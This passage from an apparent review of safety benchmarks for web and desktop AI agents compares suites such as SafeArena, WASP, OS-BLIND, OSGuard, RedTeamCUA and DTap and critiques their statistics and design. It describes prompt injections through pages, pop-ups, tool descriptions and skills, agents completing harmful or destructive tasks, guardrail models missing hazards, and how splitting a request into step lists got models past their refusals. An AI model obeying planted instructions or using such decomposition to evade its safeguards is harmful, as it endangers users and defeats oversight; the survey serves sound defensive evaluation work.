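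SafeArena has a similar problem with its denominator. In its main result, as judged by a language model, GPT-4o completed 34.7% of harmful tasks and Qwen2-VL completed 27.3%. The automatic checks reverse the order, with 22.8% for GPT-4o and 26.0% for Qwen2-VL. The two sets of figures probably don't cover the same tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 250 comes to 34.7%, but 52 out of 150 does, and 41 out of 150 comes to 27.3%, so the language model's figures seem to cover only the 150 tasks that people wrote by hand. On those tasks, the automatic checks put GPT-4o at 20.7%, which makes the gap between the two methods 14 points rather than about 12.

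### Site, task or place of the injection

Ying and colleagues give the fullest breakdown by site, and the differences look large. In the shop and the administration panel, pop-ups and deceptive adverts succeeded nearly every time against most types of agent. On GitLab, planted text was the strongest attack, with success rates near 100% against a wide range of models. On the forum, jailbreaks worked especially well against general-purpose models. On the classified adverts site, both attacks that come through the user's request had high success rates.

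An overall rate can hide differences of this size between sites. Planted text succeeded against GLM-4.5V in 5 of 30 cases (16.7%). A model could get the same score by failing all five cases on GitLab and none of the 25 on other sites.

The paper explains the pattern by the character of each site. For example, it says that agents in a shop readily click anything that seems to move the purchase forward, and that technical jargon on GitLab makes a planted command look normal. Both ideas are plausible, but the study's design can't test them. Outside the jailbreaks, each combination of site and attack has only five tasks, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 48% for tasks of that kind. Ying and colleagues used standard attack templates on every site, which removes some differences in wording, but the user's task still changes with the site. The GitLab result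 could therefore come from GitLab itself or from the five tasks used there.

For deceptive adverts too, the summary by site needs checking against the totals. Two of the nine models, UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis, fell for adverts in only 3.3% of all cases, so they can't have failed nearly every time in the shop. Both were trained specifically to operate screens, so the model matters here at least as much as the site.

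Other evidence suggests that scores on the same site can vary greatly with the task. GPT-4o completed 82% of WASP's user tasks while under attack but, without any attack, completed only 19% of WebArena's original tasks for the same two sites. Evtimov and colleagues chose easy user tasks for WASP so that agents would get far enough for the attack to matter.

SafeArena shows the same thing for harmful requests. By the automatic checks, GPT-4o completed 13% of the misinformation tasks that people wrote by hand and 50% of those that a model had drafted. For harassment, it completed 27% of the handwritten tasks and none of the drafted ones. Both sets of tasks used the same sites and harm categories. Each category had only 30 handwritten and 20 drafted tasks, but the gaps are too wide to be due entirely to chance.

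The amount of data on a site can also affect results. In one pair of SafeArena tasks, one harmful and one safe, GPT-4o listed the cheap items in the weapons category but failed to list the cheap women's shoes. Tur and colleagues say this happened because the researchers had added only a few weapons, while the shop stocked a great many shoes. The agent's success on only the harmful task could be mistaken for malice if the difference in list length is overlooked.

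The agent's starting page also affects the results. When Tur and colleagues started agents partway through a harmful task instead of on the site's home page, GPT-4o's completion rate on the handwritten tasks rose from 21% to 31%. Its refusal rate over the whole suite fell by only three percentage points, so much of the rise probably came from having less of the site to navigate.

Tur and colleagues also chart completion rates for each of their four sites. They tried to spread the handwritten tasks in each harm category evenly across the sites, which makes the comparison fairer than if all the harassment tasks were on the forum. But the sites allow different actions. Harassment means posting a comment on the forum and sending a message to a customer in the administration panel, so a difference in completion rates between the two could come from the number of clicks each task takes.

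In ST-WebAgentBench, the number and kind of rules vary by site, which makes the effect of the site hard to separate from the effect of the rules. GitLab tasks average 7.8 rules each, and the hardest SuiteCRM tasks average 18.6. The share of tasks that agents completed without a violation fell from 18.2% with one active rule to 7.1% with five or more, so an agent could do worse on SuiteCRM because there were more rules to break. Only 47 of the 197 GitLab tasks require the agent to ask for consent, compared with all eight tasks in the administration panel. Levy and colleagues report their main results for the three applications together.

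A better test of the site's effect would change only the site and keep the user's job, the attacker's goal and the position of the planted text as similar as possible. WASP has some of what this test needs. Giving a thumbs-up to a GitLab issue is much like upvoting a forum post, both sites have comments, and each site has an attacker goal of deleting something the user owns. Comparing only such matched cases would show the effect of the site more clearly than comparing all 48 GitLab cases with all 36 forum cases. WASP's main results combine the two sites.

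These four papers tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Current agents would do better at the tasks and probably at resisting the attacks. The test suites' designs confound the effects of site and task, so rerunning them on newer models won't separate the two.

### Linked applications and real websites

Syros and colleagues, from Northeastern University and Mozilla, used The Zoo instead of WebArena because WebArena's sites are isolated from one another. The Zoo is an open-source simulated web where services such as email, social networks and shops run on one private network and can exchange data. Like WebArena's sites, its applications return to a fixed starting state, and a tester can inspect all their stored data. The Zoo is also lighter to run, with pages up to 16 times smaller.

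MUZZLE is an automated attacker that works inside WebArena's simulated websites. WASP uses injections whose page and position were chosen by hand. MUZZLE instead observes the agent doing its ordinary task, then picks places that the agent viewed and an outsider could write to. Across four applications and ten attacker goals, it found 44 working attacks, three of which crossed from one application to another. A test suite of any size would miss those three if each of its cases stayed within one site.

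The 44 is a count of discoveries, so it can't be compared with WASP's success rates, which are calculated over a fixed number of cases. A persistent search is good for finding out whether a weakness exists, but less useful for estimating how common it is, because the number found depends on how long the search runs and how effective its method is. The test also covers only four applications, even though they are connected.

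WebSP-Eval uses 28 real websites, four times as many sites as the four WebArena-based suites combined, but its 200 tasks average only about seven per site. BrowserART, a 2024 set of 100 harmful requests for browser agents, is the only earlier suite that Ying and colleagues list as using the real web.

Ying and colleagues also tried three of their agents on the live Amazon and Wikipedia sites. The agents carried out jailbreak requests and malicious clauses in many cases there too, and the researchers concluded that the threats in their suite carry over to real sites. The evidence is thin. Every rate is a multiple of 20%, which suggests five trials per combination, so a single run could move a score by 20 points. For example, GPT-5 carried out the malicious clause in 60% of trials on Wikipedia and 40% on Amazon, which may be a difference of one trial.

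The trial also left out all four attacks that come through the page, because the researchers didn't control what the live sites displayed. This is a serious gap in the evidence on variety, because a malicious request is the same text on every site, while an injection depends on where a site lets strangers write and how it displays what they wrote. The attacks most likely to vary between websites are therefore the hardest to test on real ones. Researchers can't responsibly plant hostile instructions in Amazon's reviews, where other people's agents might read them. They also can't run SafeArena's harassment tasks on the real Reddit, because any successful attempt would harass real people.

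Tests on real sites are also hard to repeat. If a shop redesigns its checkout between two agents' runs, the second agent takes a different test. If the first agent changes an account setting, someone has to change it back. A site may also block one agent as a bot and let another through, and the blocked agent will look safe because it did nothing. But deployed agents do meet redesigns, bot checks and half-finished settings, so a test that removes them all measures behaviour in unusually stable conditions.

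Whether repeatability or variety matters more depends on the purpose of the test. To find out whether a defence lowers the attack success rate, or whether one model resists attacks better than another, a researcher needs both runs to face the same pages, so a private copy is the obvious choice. For estimating how an agent will behave on a website nobody has tested, a noisy result from 28 sites may be more useful than a precise one from six. A team could also do both by running the full set of attacks on private copies, then repeating the harmless part of the tasks on live sites to see whether the agent behaves similarly there.

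Tests that use private copies of websites cover few sites partly because of cost. In principle, a test could include hundreds of such copies, and newer suites such as WebHarbor add many more environments in an attempt to increase variety.

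## Safety tests built on OSWorld's desktop

An agent that controls a whole computer can do things that a browser agent can't, such as deleting files, running commands and changing system settings. Several teams test the safety of such agents on the same simulated desktop, OSWorld, much as tests of web agents reuse WebArena.

### OSWorld's virtual machine

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OSWorld* to test ability, not safety. It runs Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, in a virtual machine (a complete computer run in software). Damage to files and settings stays inside the virtual machine, and the tester can restore a saved copy of the whole system before the next task.

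The tasks centre on eight applications: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VS Code editor for programmers, the VLC media player, the GIMP image editor and LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The agent can also use basic tools such as the terminal and the file manager. It receives a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the items on the screen, and outputs short code snippets that move the mouse, click or type.

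Each task has a configuration file that specifies the user's instruction, the saved state to load, the files to download, the windows to open, and the check to run at the end. For example, if the user wants Amazon's cookies deleted, the check reads the cookies stored in Chrome. The 369 Ubuntu tasks have 302 different starting states and 134 different checking functions, and 101 of the tasks need more than one application.

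Many of these tasks are arguably more realistic than AgentDojo's. Xie and colleagues collected them from forums, tutorials, how-to sites and videos, and used views and votes to judge which were popular. They took another 84 from other benchmarks. They found few multi-application tasks online, so they invented many of those. The sample probably leans towards tasks people have to look up, which may not be the ones they would give to an agent.

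In 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of OSWorld's tasks, and people completed 72.36%. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus at 73.33%. If an agent has a low harm rate on this desktop, inability is therefore a less likely reason than it was in 2024.

Small changes to the desktop made early agents fail more often. Xie and colleagues picked 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did fairly well, then moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with other programs. GPT-4V's success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%. Newer agents are presumably less sensitive to such changes, but the result shows how much can vary without adding an application.

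### Four suites on one desktop

OS-Harm includes both malicious users and hostile environments. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger suite that does the same. All the instructions in OS-BLIND, by Ding and colleagues, are harmless. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) takes existing OSWorld tasks and changes the setting around them.

| Suite | Tasks | Source of harm | Scoring |
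|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 150 | Malicious user, injection or the model's own misbehaviour | Model judge |
| RiOSWorld | 492 | Hostile environment (254) or a malicious or careless user (238) | Fixed rules for harm done, model judge for harm intended |
| OS-BLIND | 300 | Deceptive environment (159) or ordinary work with a harmful result (141) | Model judge with notes on each task; click position for 50 pop-up tasks |
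| OSGuard | 45 | Ordinary work in a setting with added hazards | Fixed rules for the job and for safety |

Of these suites, OSGuard reuses OSWorld's tasks most directly. Its 45 tasks come from 40 OSWorld tasks, with the instructions unchanged. Yang and colleagues took some task ideas from OSWorld, SafeArena and a study of pop-ups, and others from their own brainstorming and a language model. All of OS-BLIND's tasks are handwritten.

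These tests use nearly the same applications as OSWorld. OS-BLIND keeps seven of OSWorld's eight and replaces Thunderbird with a simulated Gmail. OSGuard's tasks use Chrome, Thunderbird, VS Code, LibreOffice and the system's own tools. RiOSWorld groups its tasks by activity, such as office work, coding or social media.

The hazards overlap too, partly because Ding and colleagues based their 12 harm categories on earlier suites, including OS-Harm and RiOSWorld. RiOSWorld and OS-BLIND each have 50 pop-up tasks, and both test phishing, with 88 tasks in RiOSWorld and 64 in OS-BLIND.

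Two tests can score the same hazard differently. In RiOSWorld, reaching a phishing page can be enough for the agent to fail. In OS-BLIND, an agent that opens the page and leaves without entering any personal information passes. RiOSWorld also counts a click on a pop-up as harm. Yang and colleagues saw agents aim for the close button and miss, so part of the score measures mouse control. Ding and colleagues object that some of the pop-ups stay open even when the agent clicks the close button.

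RiOSWorld's average of 59.64% across ten models also needs careful interpretation, since Yang and colleagues chose the tasks partly because agents fail them. They ran candidate tasks several times and favoured those that often ended in harm, and they made the harm easier to trigger in some difficult tasks.

Of these suites, RiOSWorld comes closest to reporting results by application, because it groups them by activity. The table shows how often each model carried out the harm when the risk came from the user.

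| Activity (tasks) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System operations (30) | 86.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Web (42) | 90.2% | 95.2% | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| Code (41) | 80.5% | 75.0% | 86.3% | 92.7% |
| Social media (30) | 23.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Office (22) | 90.5% | 19.1% | 9.1% | 52.4% |
| Multimedia (50) | 96.0% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 75.6% |

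These models are old, but their results show how the choice of tasks can affect a comparison. All four look about equally unsafe in system operations but very different in office work, so a suite with only one of the two would make the gap between them look much smaller or larger.

Models also score low on office tasks for different reasons. The model judge rated GPT-4.1 as intending the harm in every office task, though it completed few, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as intending it in only 36.4%. On social media tasks, the judge found intent in 87.7% of cases on average across the ten models, which completed the harm in 21.5%. The harms also differ by activity. One terminal command can wreck a system, while an office task may require a whole fraudulent document. As with the WebArena suites, the comparison can't separate the effect of the application from that of the task.

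### Harmless instructions in OS-BLIND

OS-BLIND keeps the desktop fixed and varies the user's task in which the danger appears. In one task, a teacher asks the agent to copy feedback from a text file into a student's essay as a comment. The request is routine, but the file is full of insults, and the agent fails if it pastes them in.

Ding and colleagues don't report results by application, but their results vary widely by type of harm. The table gives the attack success rate within three attempts for eight of the 12 categories.

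| Harm (tasks) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups (50) | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Phishing for credentials (64) | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Risky financial sites (20) | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Data theft (25) | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Malware (32) | 50.0% | 28.1% |
| System sabotage (14) | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Code injection (13) | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Harassment (12) | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| All tasks (300) | 73.0% | 48.0% |

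Opus avoided harm in 75 more tasks than Sonnet. Pop-ups account for a third of that lead but only a sixth of the suite. On risky financial sites, Opus failed one more task than Sonnet. As in SecureWebArena, the gap between models depends on the mix of cases.

Models can also treat much the same danger differently depending on where it appears. When a suspicious script arrived by email, Opus opened the file, noticed names that revealed its purpose and refused to run it. Neither model ever read the script before running it when it was part of a tidy programming project with proper instructions.

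Both models almost always refused at the first step or not at all. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models check for danger when they first see the task and rarely check again. If so, an agent may look more careful in a suite whose tasks all start with the dangerous page already open than in one where the page appears at step six.

The clearest evidence that task type matters comes from running the same models on OS-Harm, which uses the same desktop. The attack success rate there was only 9.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 9.3% for Opus, so these results alone would suggest that the two models are equally safe. OS-Harm includes openly malicious requests, which these models are good at refusing, though some of the gap between the suites may also come from their different definitions of harm.

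The software around the model has a large effect too. In CoAct-1, one model splits the job into steps and another carries them out. With GPT-5 giving the steps to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate on OS-BLIND rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but not within CoAct-1. The attack success rate on these tasks was 27.9% with the user's original request and 79.1% with the same job written out as a list of steps. The list seems to hide the purpose that would have led the model to refuse.

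### The same instruction in a changed setting

OSGuard's tests involve no attacker. In one original OSWorld task, the user wants all YouTube pages removed from the browsing history. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added two pages to the history from other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. An agent that searches for the word and deletes every result will remove the YouTube pages, but also two entries it should have kept.

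Each task can still be completed safely. The researchers used only tasks that their agent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, could complete in the original setting, so a failure is unlikely to mean that the agent lacked the basic ability. To get credit, the agent must pass both OSWorld's original check and new checks on, for example, whether a file or setting is still intact.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely (62.2%). In the other 17 (37.8%), it did what the user asked but broke at least one safety condition. OSWorld's checks would have counted all 45 as successes. With so few tasks, the true rate of unsafe completions for tasks of this kind could plausibly be from about 25% to 52%.

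According to the paper's task descriptions, the risk in 20 of the 45 tasks is that the agent will change the wrong thing, such as a blank document placed in front of the real one. In another 11, the risk is that it will delete or overwrite something. Only five tasks concern settings that the agent should preserve, and one concerns files outside the folder it should be working in. Claude did best on the settings tasks and worst on those involving deleting and overwriting.

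Some of the safety conditions are debatable. In one task, the user asks the agent to save some slides as "pre.pptx" on the desktop, where a file with that name already exists. The agent passes if it saves the slides under another name, which protects the old file but isn't what the user asked for. Many people would want the agent to ask first.

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also tested a guardrail, a second model that approves or blocks each action before it happens. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe completions stayed at 28. The guardrail stopped two runs altogether, one of which would have been safe.

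A separate test measured how well Gemini judged single actions. It judged all 49 actions from ordinary OSWorld runs correctly, but only 50.0% of the 58 actions from settings with added hazards. The perfect score is weak evidence of skill, because all 49 ordinary actions were acceptable and a guardrail that approved everything would have matched it. That guardrail would have scored 53% on the 58 actions from the changed settings, slightly more than Gemini, which suggests that Gemini had little ability to recognise these hazards.

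### Adding hazards automatically

Kang and colleagues automated the writing of tasks and hazards in SCOPE-Gen, which produces training material for agents rather than a test. Four language models take turns. The first writes a task for a given application, the second creates the files and the starting state, and the third writes the check. The fourth produces one correct result and several results with realistic mistakes. A program then confirms that the check, $e$, gives the right scores:

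$$e(s_0)=0,\qquad e(s^{+})=1,\qquad e(s^{-}_k)<1 \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $s^{+}$ is the correct result, and each $s^{-}_k$ is a flawed one. If the check fails, the third model rewrites it, and SCOPE-Gen discards the task after two failed repairs.

SCOPE-Gen then adds one of five hazards to a task that has passed: a pop-up, misleading text on the screen, a fake website, irrelevant login details, or a note that ends with malicious instructions. The user's goal and the check stay the same, and a safe way to finish remains. A second program checks for the forbidden action after every step, so an agent that causes harm and then undoes it still fails. OSGuard's checks mostly examine the final state, so they could miss such a run.

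The process adds new hazards but no new applications. The paired tasks use the same applications by design, and the only additions are a few local pages, such as an imitation website or a login form. The pop-ups are images laid over the screenshot, not real windows. Kang and colleagues made 914 hazard tasks this way, about 20 times as many as OSGuard has, but from only five families.

SCOPE-Gen can put the same pop-up over a spreadsheet, an email program or a code editor, so a researcher could use it to compare applications while keeping the hazard constant. That could help answer a question the WebArena suites left open, but Kang and colleagues report only overall results.

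Those results suggest that practice with a few hazards carries over poorly to others, even on the same desktop. When Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on ordinary tasks, the attack success rate on OS-BLIND was 93.3%. Adding 460 runs in which an agent had noticed a hazard and finished safely lowered the rate only to 87.0%. Adding 81 examples of refusal instead lowered it to 32.3%. Refusal scores well on OS-BLIND because an agent that stops can't do the harm. But phishing and pop-ups make up more than a third of OS-BLIND's tasks, and the 460 runs came from hazard families that included both, so one might have expected those runs to lower the rate further.

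### A desktop joined to web applications

OSWorld's browser has access to the live internet, which makes it risky to plant attacks on web pages. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) instead connects the desktop to private copies of three web applications: the forum from WebArena, the file-sharing service OwnCloud and the chat program RocketChat. An attack can start on a website and cause damage on the computer. In some cases, the agent also sends the user's local files back out through a website.

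The resulting suite, RTC-Bench, has 864 cases. It pairs each of nine user tasks with each of 24 attacker goals and has four versions of each pair, which combine a vague or detailed request with an injection in plain language or code. All nine user tasks involve finding technical help online and acting on it, by installing software, changing system settings or setting up a project. The suite adds applications and routes for an attack, but it covers a narrow range of user tasks.

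Liao and colleagues started most of their agents on the page that contained the injection, because some agents couldn't find it by themselves. From there, attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 42.9% of cases and against OpenAI's Operator in 7.6%. When agents had to navigate to the page themselves, the rates were 83% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Results from the two setups aren't comparable, so they don't show that newer models are more vulnerable.

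The 83% for Claude 4.5 Opus is also far above its rates on OS-BLIND and OS-Harm, though the three suites differ in scoring and set-up as well as tasks.

### Windows, macOS and phones

OS-BLIND, OSGuard and RedTeamCUA all use Ubuntu, which few office workers have on their computers. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which puts Windows' market share at 73%, adapted OSWorld's framework to Windows. *Agent S* (2024) tested one agent design on both systems and reports that the Windows version has 154 tasks. Windows Agent Arena measures ability, but researchers could add hazards to its tasks as they did with OSWorld's. OSWorld's software also supports macOS, though its published tasks cover only Ubuntu and Windows.

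Other safety suites test agents on phones. Yang and colleagues list MobileSafetyBench, with 80 risky tasks on a simulated Android phone, and Ding and colleagues list MobileRisk, with 102. Both the device and the tasks differ from those in the desktop suites, so either could explain a gap between phone and desktop scores.

To measure how the operating system affects safety, a researcher would have to run the same hazard on two systems. In 2024, Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison for ability by adapting 43 Ubuntu tasks to Windows. GPT-4V's success rate was 4.88% on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.7. They concluded that findings from OSWorld transfer to Windows "with a high degree of reliability".

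On 43 tasks, those rates amount to about two successes on Ubuntu and one on Windows, too few to support that conclusion. If the Windows success was on one of the two tasks the agent also completed on Ubuntu, the correlation would be 0.70. The result seems to depend on a single task, and it concerns ability rather than safety.

Many of OSGuard's tasks would work on both Linux and Windows, so they would be a good starting point for a proper comparison. On either system, a file with the same name can already exist, or the wrong document can be open in front of the right one. Other tasks depend on Linux, such as one in which the agent must change file permissions without unlocking protected folders. Windows has a different permission system, so a tester would need to design a new hazard, and the two scores would not be directly comparable.

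## Suites that add many more environments

Several projects have tried to cover more environments, some by writing hundreds of small sets of tools and others by copying commercial products one at a time. Their totals range from 10 environments to 349, but they count different things. *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists AgentDojo as having 10 environments, while AgentDojo's makers count four. It lists InjecAgent as having 36, the number of toolkits in the catalogue InjecAgent drew on, although InjecAgent's user cases involve only 17 tools.

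### Agent-SafetyBench and AgentLAB

In Agent-SafetyBench, an environment is a short Python program with a list of the tools it offers. It has no graphical interface, and each test case supplies its own data. The ContentModeration environment, for example, has one tool that fetches statistics and another that checks whether a piece of information is correct. In one test case, the user asks for the current infection rate. The first tool returns 50%, and the second would show that this figure is wrong. The agent fails if it reports the figure without checking it.

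Zhang and colleagues report 349 of these environments and 2,000 cases, 250 for each of eight kinds of risk. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which reuses the suite, counts 1,897 cases that involve at least one environment and 103 that involve none. That is about five cases per environment, far fewer than in AgentDojo, where Workspace alone now has 560.

Language models generated most of the environments. The researchers first collected 876 cases, mainly by revising cases from earlier suites, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. When they used GPT-4o to write more, its output kept repeating the same few topics. They then used three models to generate 300 environment names and had GPT-4o use a random one in each new case, which produced another 1,124 cases.

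This did broaden the subject matter, adding environments such as OceanCurrentPredictor, NanorobotController and MindCloning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tools have no real-world use yet, but included them because AI systems may move into new and risky fields. A test with a mind-cloning tool can show whether an agent is careful with something unfamiliar, but it provides little evidence about how the agent would handle a hospital's booking system.

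Environments with different names can also present similar situations. Switching off the alarms in a smart city may involve much the same decision as switching them off in a nanorobot laboratory. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) argues that safety cases written by prompting models tend to cover obvious failures and miss rare ones. The 349 environments are therefore stronger evidence that the topics vary than that the dangers do.

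The suite's released version does not check whether the agent finishes the user's task. *Evolution Under Fire* adds a model judge for this, but only for the 735 cases in which the request can be fulfilled. In many of the others, an agent that did nothing would probably look safe, though some cases require action, such as raising the alarm when there is a fire.

*AgentLAB* (2026) has fewer environments but more cases in each, with 644 malicious tasks across 28 environments, or about 23 per environment. It tests five types of attack that unfold over many turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall attack success rate of 28.9% is the unweighted average of its rates for the five types, which range from 0% to 73.3%. Because these rates vary so much, a different mix of attacks could change the overall rate a great deal even if the environments stayed the same.

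### DTap's copies of commercial products

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put more work into each environment in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. The team, from the company Virtue AI and six universities, built simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each environment is usually one product with its own database, web pages and tools.

The screens imitate the originals, as does the underlying HTML, which some agents read instead of looking at the page. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Chen and colleagues copied each tool's name, description, inputs and output format from the product's official MCP tools or, where none existed, from a widely used unofficial version. A tested agent therefore reads much the same tool descriptions as a deployed one, but its payments and deletions affect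 only the copy.

The paper reports "over 50" environments, but its inventory has 44 entries, with 973 tools in total. The first release of AgentDojo had 74 tools. The entries vary greatly in size. A human resources system has 57 tools, while the command line has a single tool that can run almost anything.

Some of the 44 are closely related. The tools for six Google products all follow a single outside project, and those for Chase, United Airlines, Southwest Airlines, Enterprise car hire and FedEx all follow projects by one other developer. The 16 United tools have the same descriptions as the 16 Southwest tools, so the second airline probably adds little variety. The copying isn't always exact. For example, the Google Forms tools include one that deletes all submissions to reset the test.

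The team chose environments in areas where agents take consequential actions under legal or commercial rules. For office work and customer management, it surveyed common uses of the leading products. It drew the attackers' goals from more than 60 written policies and regulations, such as PayPal's acceptable use policy and the EU AI Act. Basing each goal on an existing rule is better than inventing goals from scratch, but it doesn't show how often anyone attempts the banned acts.

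Chen and colleagues also limited planted text to places that an outsider could plausibly reach. An attacker can send an email or comment on a public page, for example, but can't write in a company's internal ticketing system. Some attacks instead alter the description of a tool or a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.

Some of the 14 domains are lines of work, such as law and medicine, and others are operating systems, such as Windows and macOS. The Browser domain is a single online shop. For each domain, the table shows the number of products listed in the inventory, the number of injection cases, and how often the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and against an agent built with Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) running Gemini 3 Pro.

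| Domain | Products listed | Injection cases | Claude Code | Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workflow | 20 | 107 | 35.8% | 65.9% |
| Customer management | 1 | 150 | 40.6% | 69.9% |
| Customer service | 1 | 101 | 23.4% | 75.1% |
| Travel | 7 | 120 | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Code | 3 | 165 | 56.0% | 77.9% |
| Browser | 1 | 82 | 4.5% | 62.2% |
| Research | 1 | 125 | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Linux files | 1 | 200 | 17.6% | 59.5% |
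| Windows | 1 | 107 | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| macOS | 1 | 53 | 20.4% | 34.6% |
| Finance | 3 | 200 | 7.1% | 60.0% |
| Legal | 1 | 200 | 26.6% | 56.3% |
| Telecom | 1 | 166 | 49.5% | 54.7% |
| Medical | 1 | 222 | 51.7% | 49.1% |
| All | 43 | 1,998 | 25.2% | 55.7% |

The human resources system is outside the 14 domains, which is why the products add up to 43. The full suite also has 1,878 misuse cases and 2,806 ordinary tasks, bringing the total to 6,682.

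Office workflow has almost half the products but only 107 injection cases, while one simulated hospital has 222. The ten domains that list only one product each together account for 70% of the injection cases. Some tasks in those ten domains also use products from other domains. For instance, a customer management task might combine Salesforce with Gmail and PayPal.

The overall rates give each domain equal weight, so the 53 macOS cases count as much as the 222 medical ones. Weighting every case equally would barely change the rates, giving 27.6% for Claude Code and 56.9% for the Google agent.

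### What lies behind the differences between domains

The rates vary much more across domains than they change with reweighting. Claude Code's rate ranges from 0% in research to 56% in code, and the Google agent's from 13.9% on Windows to 84.2% in travel. A travel company that relied on the Google agent's overall rate would underestimate the measured risk in its field by more than 28 points. The two agents' rates differ by 72.5 points in travel but are about the same in medicine.

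These results may reflect how the attacks were selected as well as the environments. An automated attacker revised each attack up to ten times, and Chen and colleagues kept only those that worked against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's agent software. They then replayed those attacks on the other agents. A low attack success rate in some domain may therefore mean that the agent resists attacks well there, or that attacks tailored to GPT-5.1 were poorly suited to that agent.

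The domains also have different baselines. Agents carried out none of the malicious office workflow goals when the researchers gave them as plain requests. In the medical misuse cases, agents took the harmful action 10.8% to 27.9% of the time with no attack added. These harms include ignoring a patient's allergy and ordering expensive, unnecessary tests. An agent can easily do either by mistake, so some of the medical attacks counted as successful may be ordinary errors.

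Ability varies by domain too. The open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 77.1% of ordinary tasks in customer service but only 4.2% in customer management, where 9.3% of injections against it succeeded. That low injection rate is more likely due to incompetence than caution. A suite this broad needs to report ability for each domain, as this one does, because an agent with a good average may still complete almost none of the tasks in one domain.

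The software around the model can matter as much as the domain. In office workflow, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.1% of the time in OpenAI's software and 26.1% of the time in another agent program, OpenClaw. But GPT-5.2 also completed fewer ordinary tasks in OpenClaw, 61.0% compared with 76.4% in OpenAI's software.

Chen and colleagues also break down the office workflow results by product. Injections succeeded most often in Google Calendar (55.6%) and Gmail (47.2%) and less often in the database service Snowflake (38.1%) and in PayPal (34.1%). They suggest that agents are more careful when actions are narrowly defined or when money is involved, including in online shopping and travel booking.

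The evidence that agents take extra care with money is mixed. Travel was the Google agent's worst domain. Within office workflow, injections aimed at financial fraud succeeded 42.5% of the time, averaged across eight combinations of model and software, compared with 34.8% for all types of harm. The researchers' other suggestion, that mailboxes and shared documents expose an agent to more text from outsiders, looks more promising. But the workflow attacks include only about ten cases per product (107 cases across 11 products), so a new set of cases could easily change the products' ranking.

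### WebHarbor's 153 websites

*WebHarbor* (2026) has far more working websites than any of the safety suites. It is meant to measure and train agents' ability, so it contains no attacks. Each environment is an offline copy of one real website with its own database, and testers can reset the environment in about seven seconds. The project took 57 contributors from 26 institutions about five months.

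The WebHarbor team took its list of sites from two earlier tests that use the live web, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Online-Mind2Web has 136 websites by its own count. The team separated services that share a web address, which raised the number to 147, then added WebVoyager's 15 and removed nine duplicates to reach 153. The list ranges from Airbnb and YouTube to the US tax authority's refund tracker and Virginia's driving licence agency. It has no email, calendar or team chat service, the kinds of product where many of DTap's office attacks succeeded.

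The copied sites contain only the pages and data that the suite's 3,518 tasks need, because rebuilding all of a site like Amazon isn't feasible. A coding agent browses the real site, builds a copy, then tries every task and adds whatever is missing. It also adds near misses, such as a product that meets every requirement except the price, so that the right answer isn't the only item in the list. Human reviewers compare the copy with the original and run the tasks themselves. On average, a finished site has 37 types of page and 1,320 images.

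The human reviewers seem to have been essential. In a pilot with 26 sites, *WebHarbor* found visual defects in 13 and broken or shallow functions in 14, such as buttons that did nothing. Each site then went through two or three rounds of review of one to two hours each, which adds up to roughly 300 to 900 hours for the whole suite. DTap took about 16,000 hours of expert work, but that figure also covers its attacks, policies and checks.

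WebHarbor fills one of the gaps in WebArena, where agents start out signed in. It has 1,117 tasks that require the agent to log in and 1,253 that make a lasting change, such as a booking or a posted review. Most of its other tasks only involve looking something up, which gives an agent fewer chances to do damage.

To turn the copies into a safety test, researchers would have to add several things:

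- **Hazards.** They would need to find the places on each site where strangers can write, such as reviews and messages, and choose attacker goals that the site's functions allow. For misuse tests, they would need requests that an agent ought to refuse.
- **Checks for harm.** The existing checks compare the database before and after a run and reject changes to unrelated records, which would catch many unwanted actions. They would need a further check to notice private data inside a message that the agent was supposed to send.
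- **Links between sites.** Each task runs on a single isolated website, so attacks that cross between services, like three of MUZZLE's, would be impossible.
- **More exact scoring.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of the test tasks according to the fixed checks and 95.4% according to a model judge. A disagreement of nearly nine points may be tolerable in a test of ability, but it would swamp a harm rate of 1% or 2%.

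*WebHarbor* could add a lot of variety. Its test set has only two tasks per site, 306 in total, so no one site dominates. Pairing each task with two attacker goals would give 612 cases, slightly fewer than AgentDojo's original 629, but spread over 153 websites instead of four workplaces.

### Ten invented sites under seven conditions

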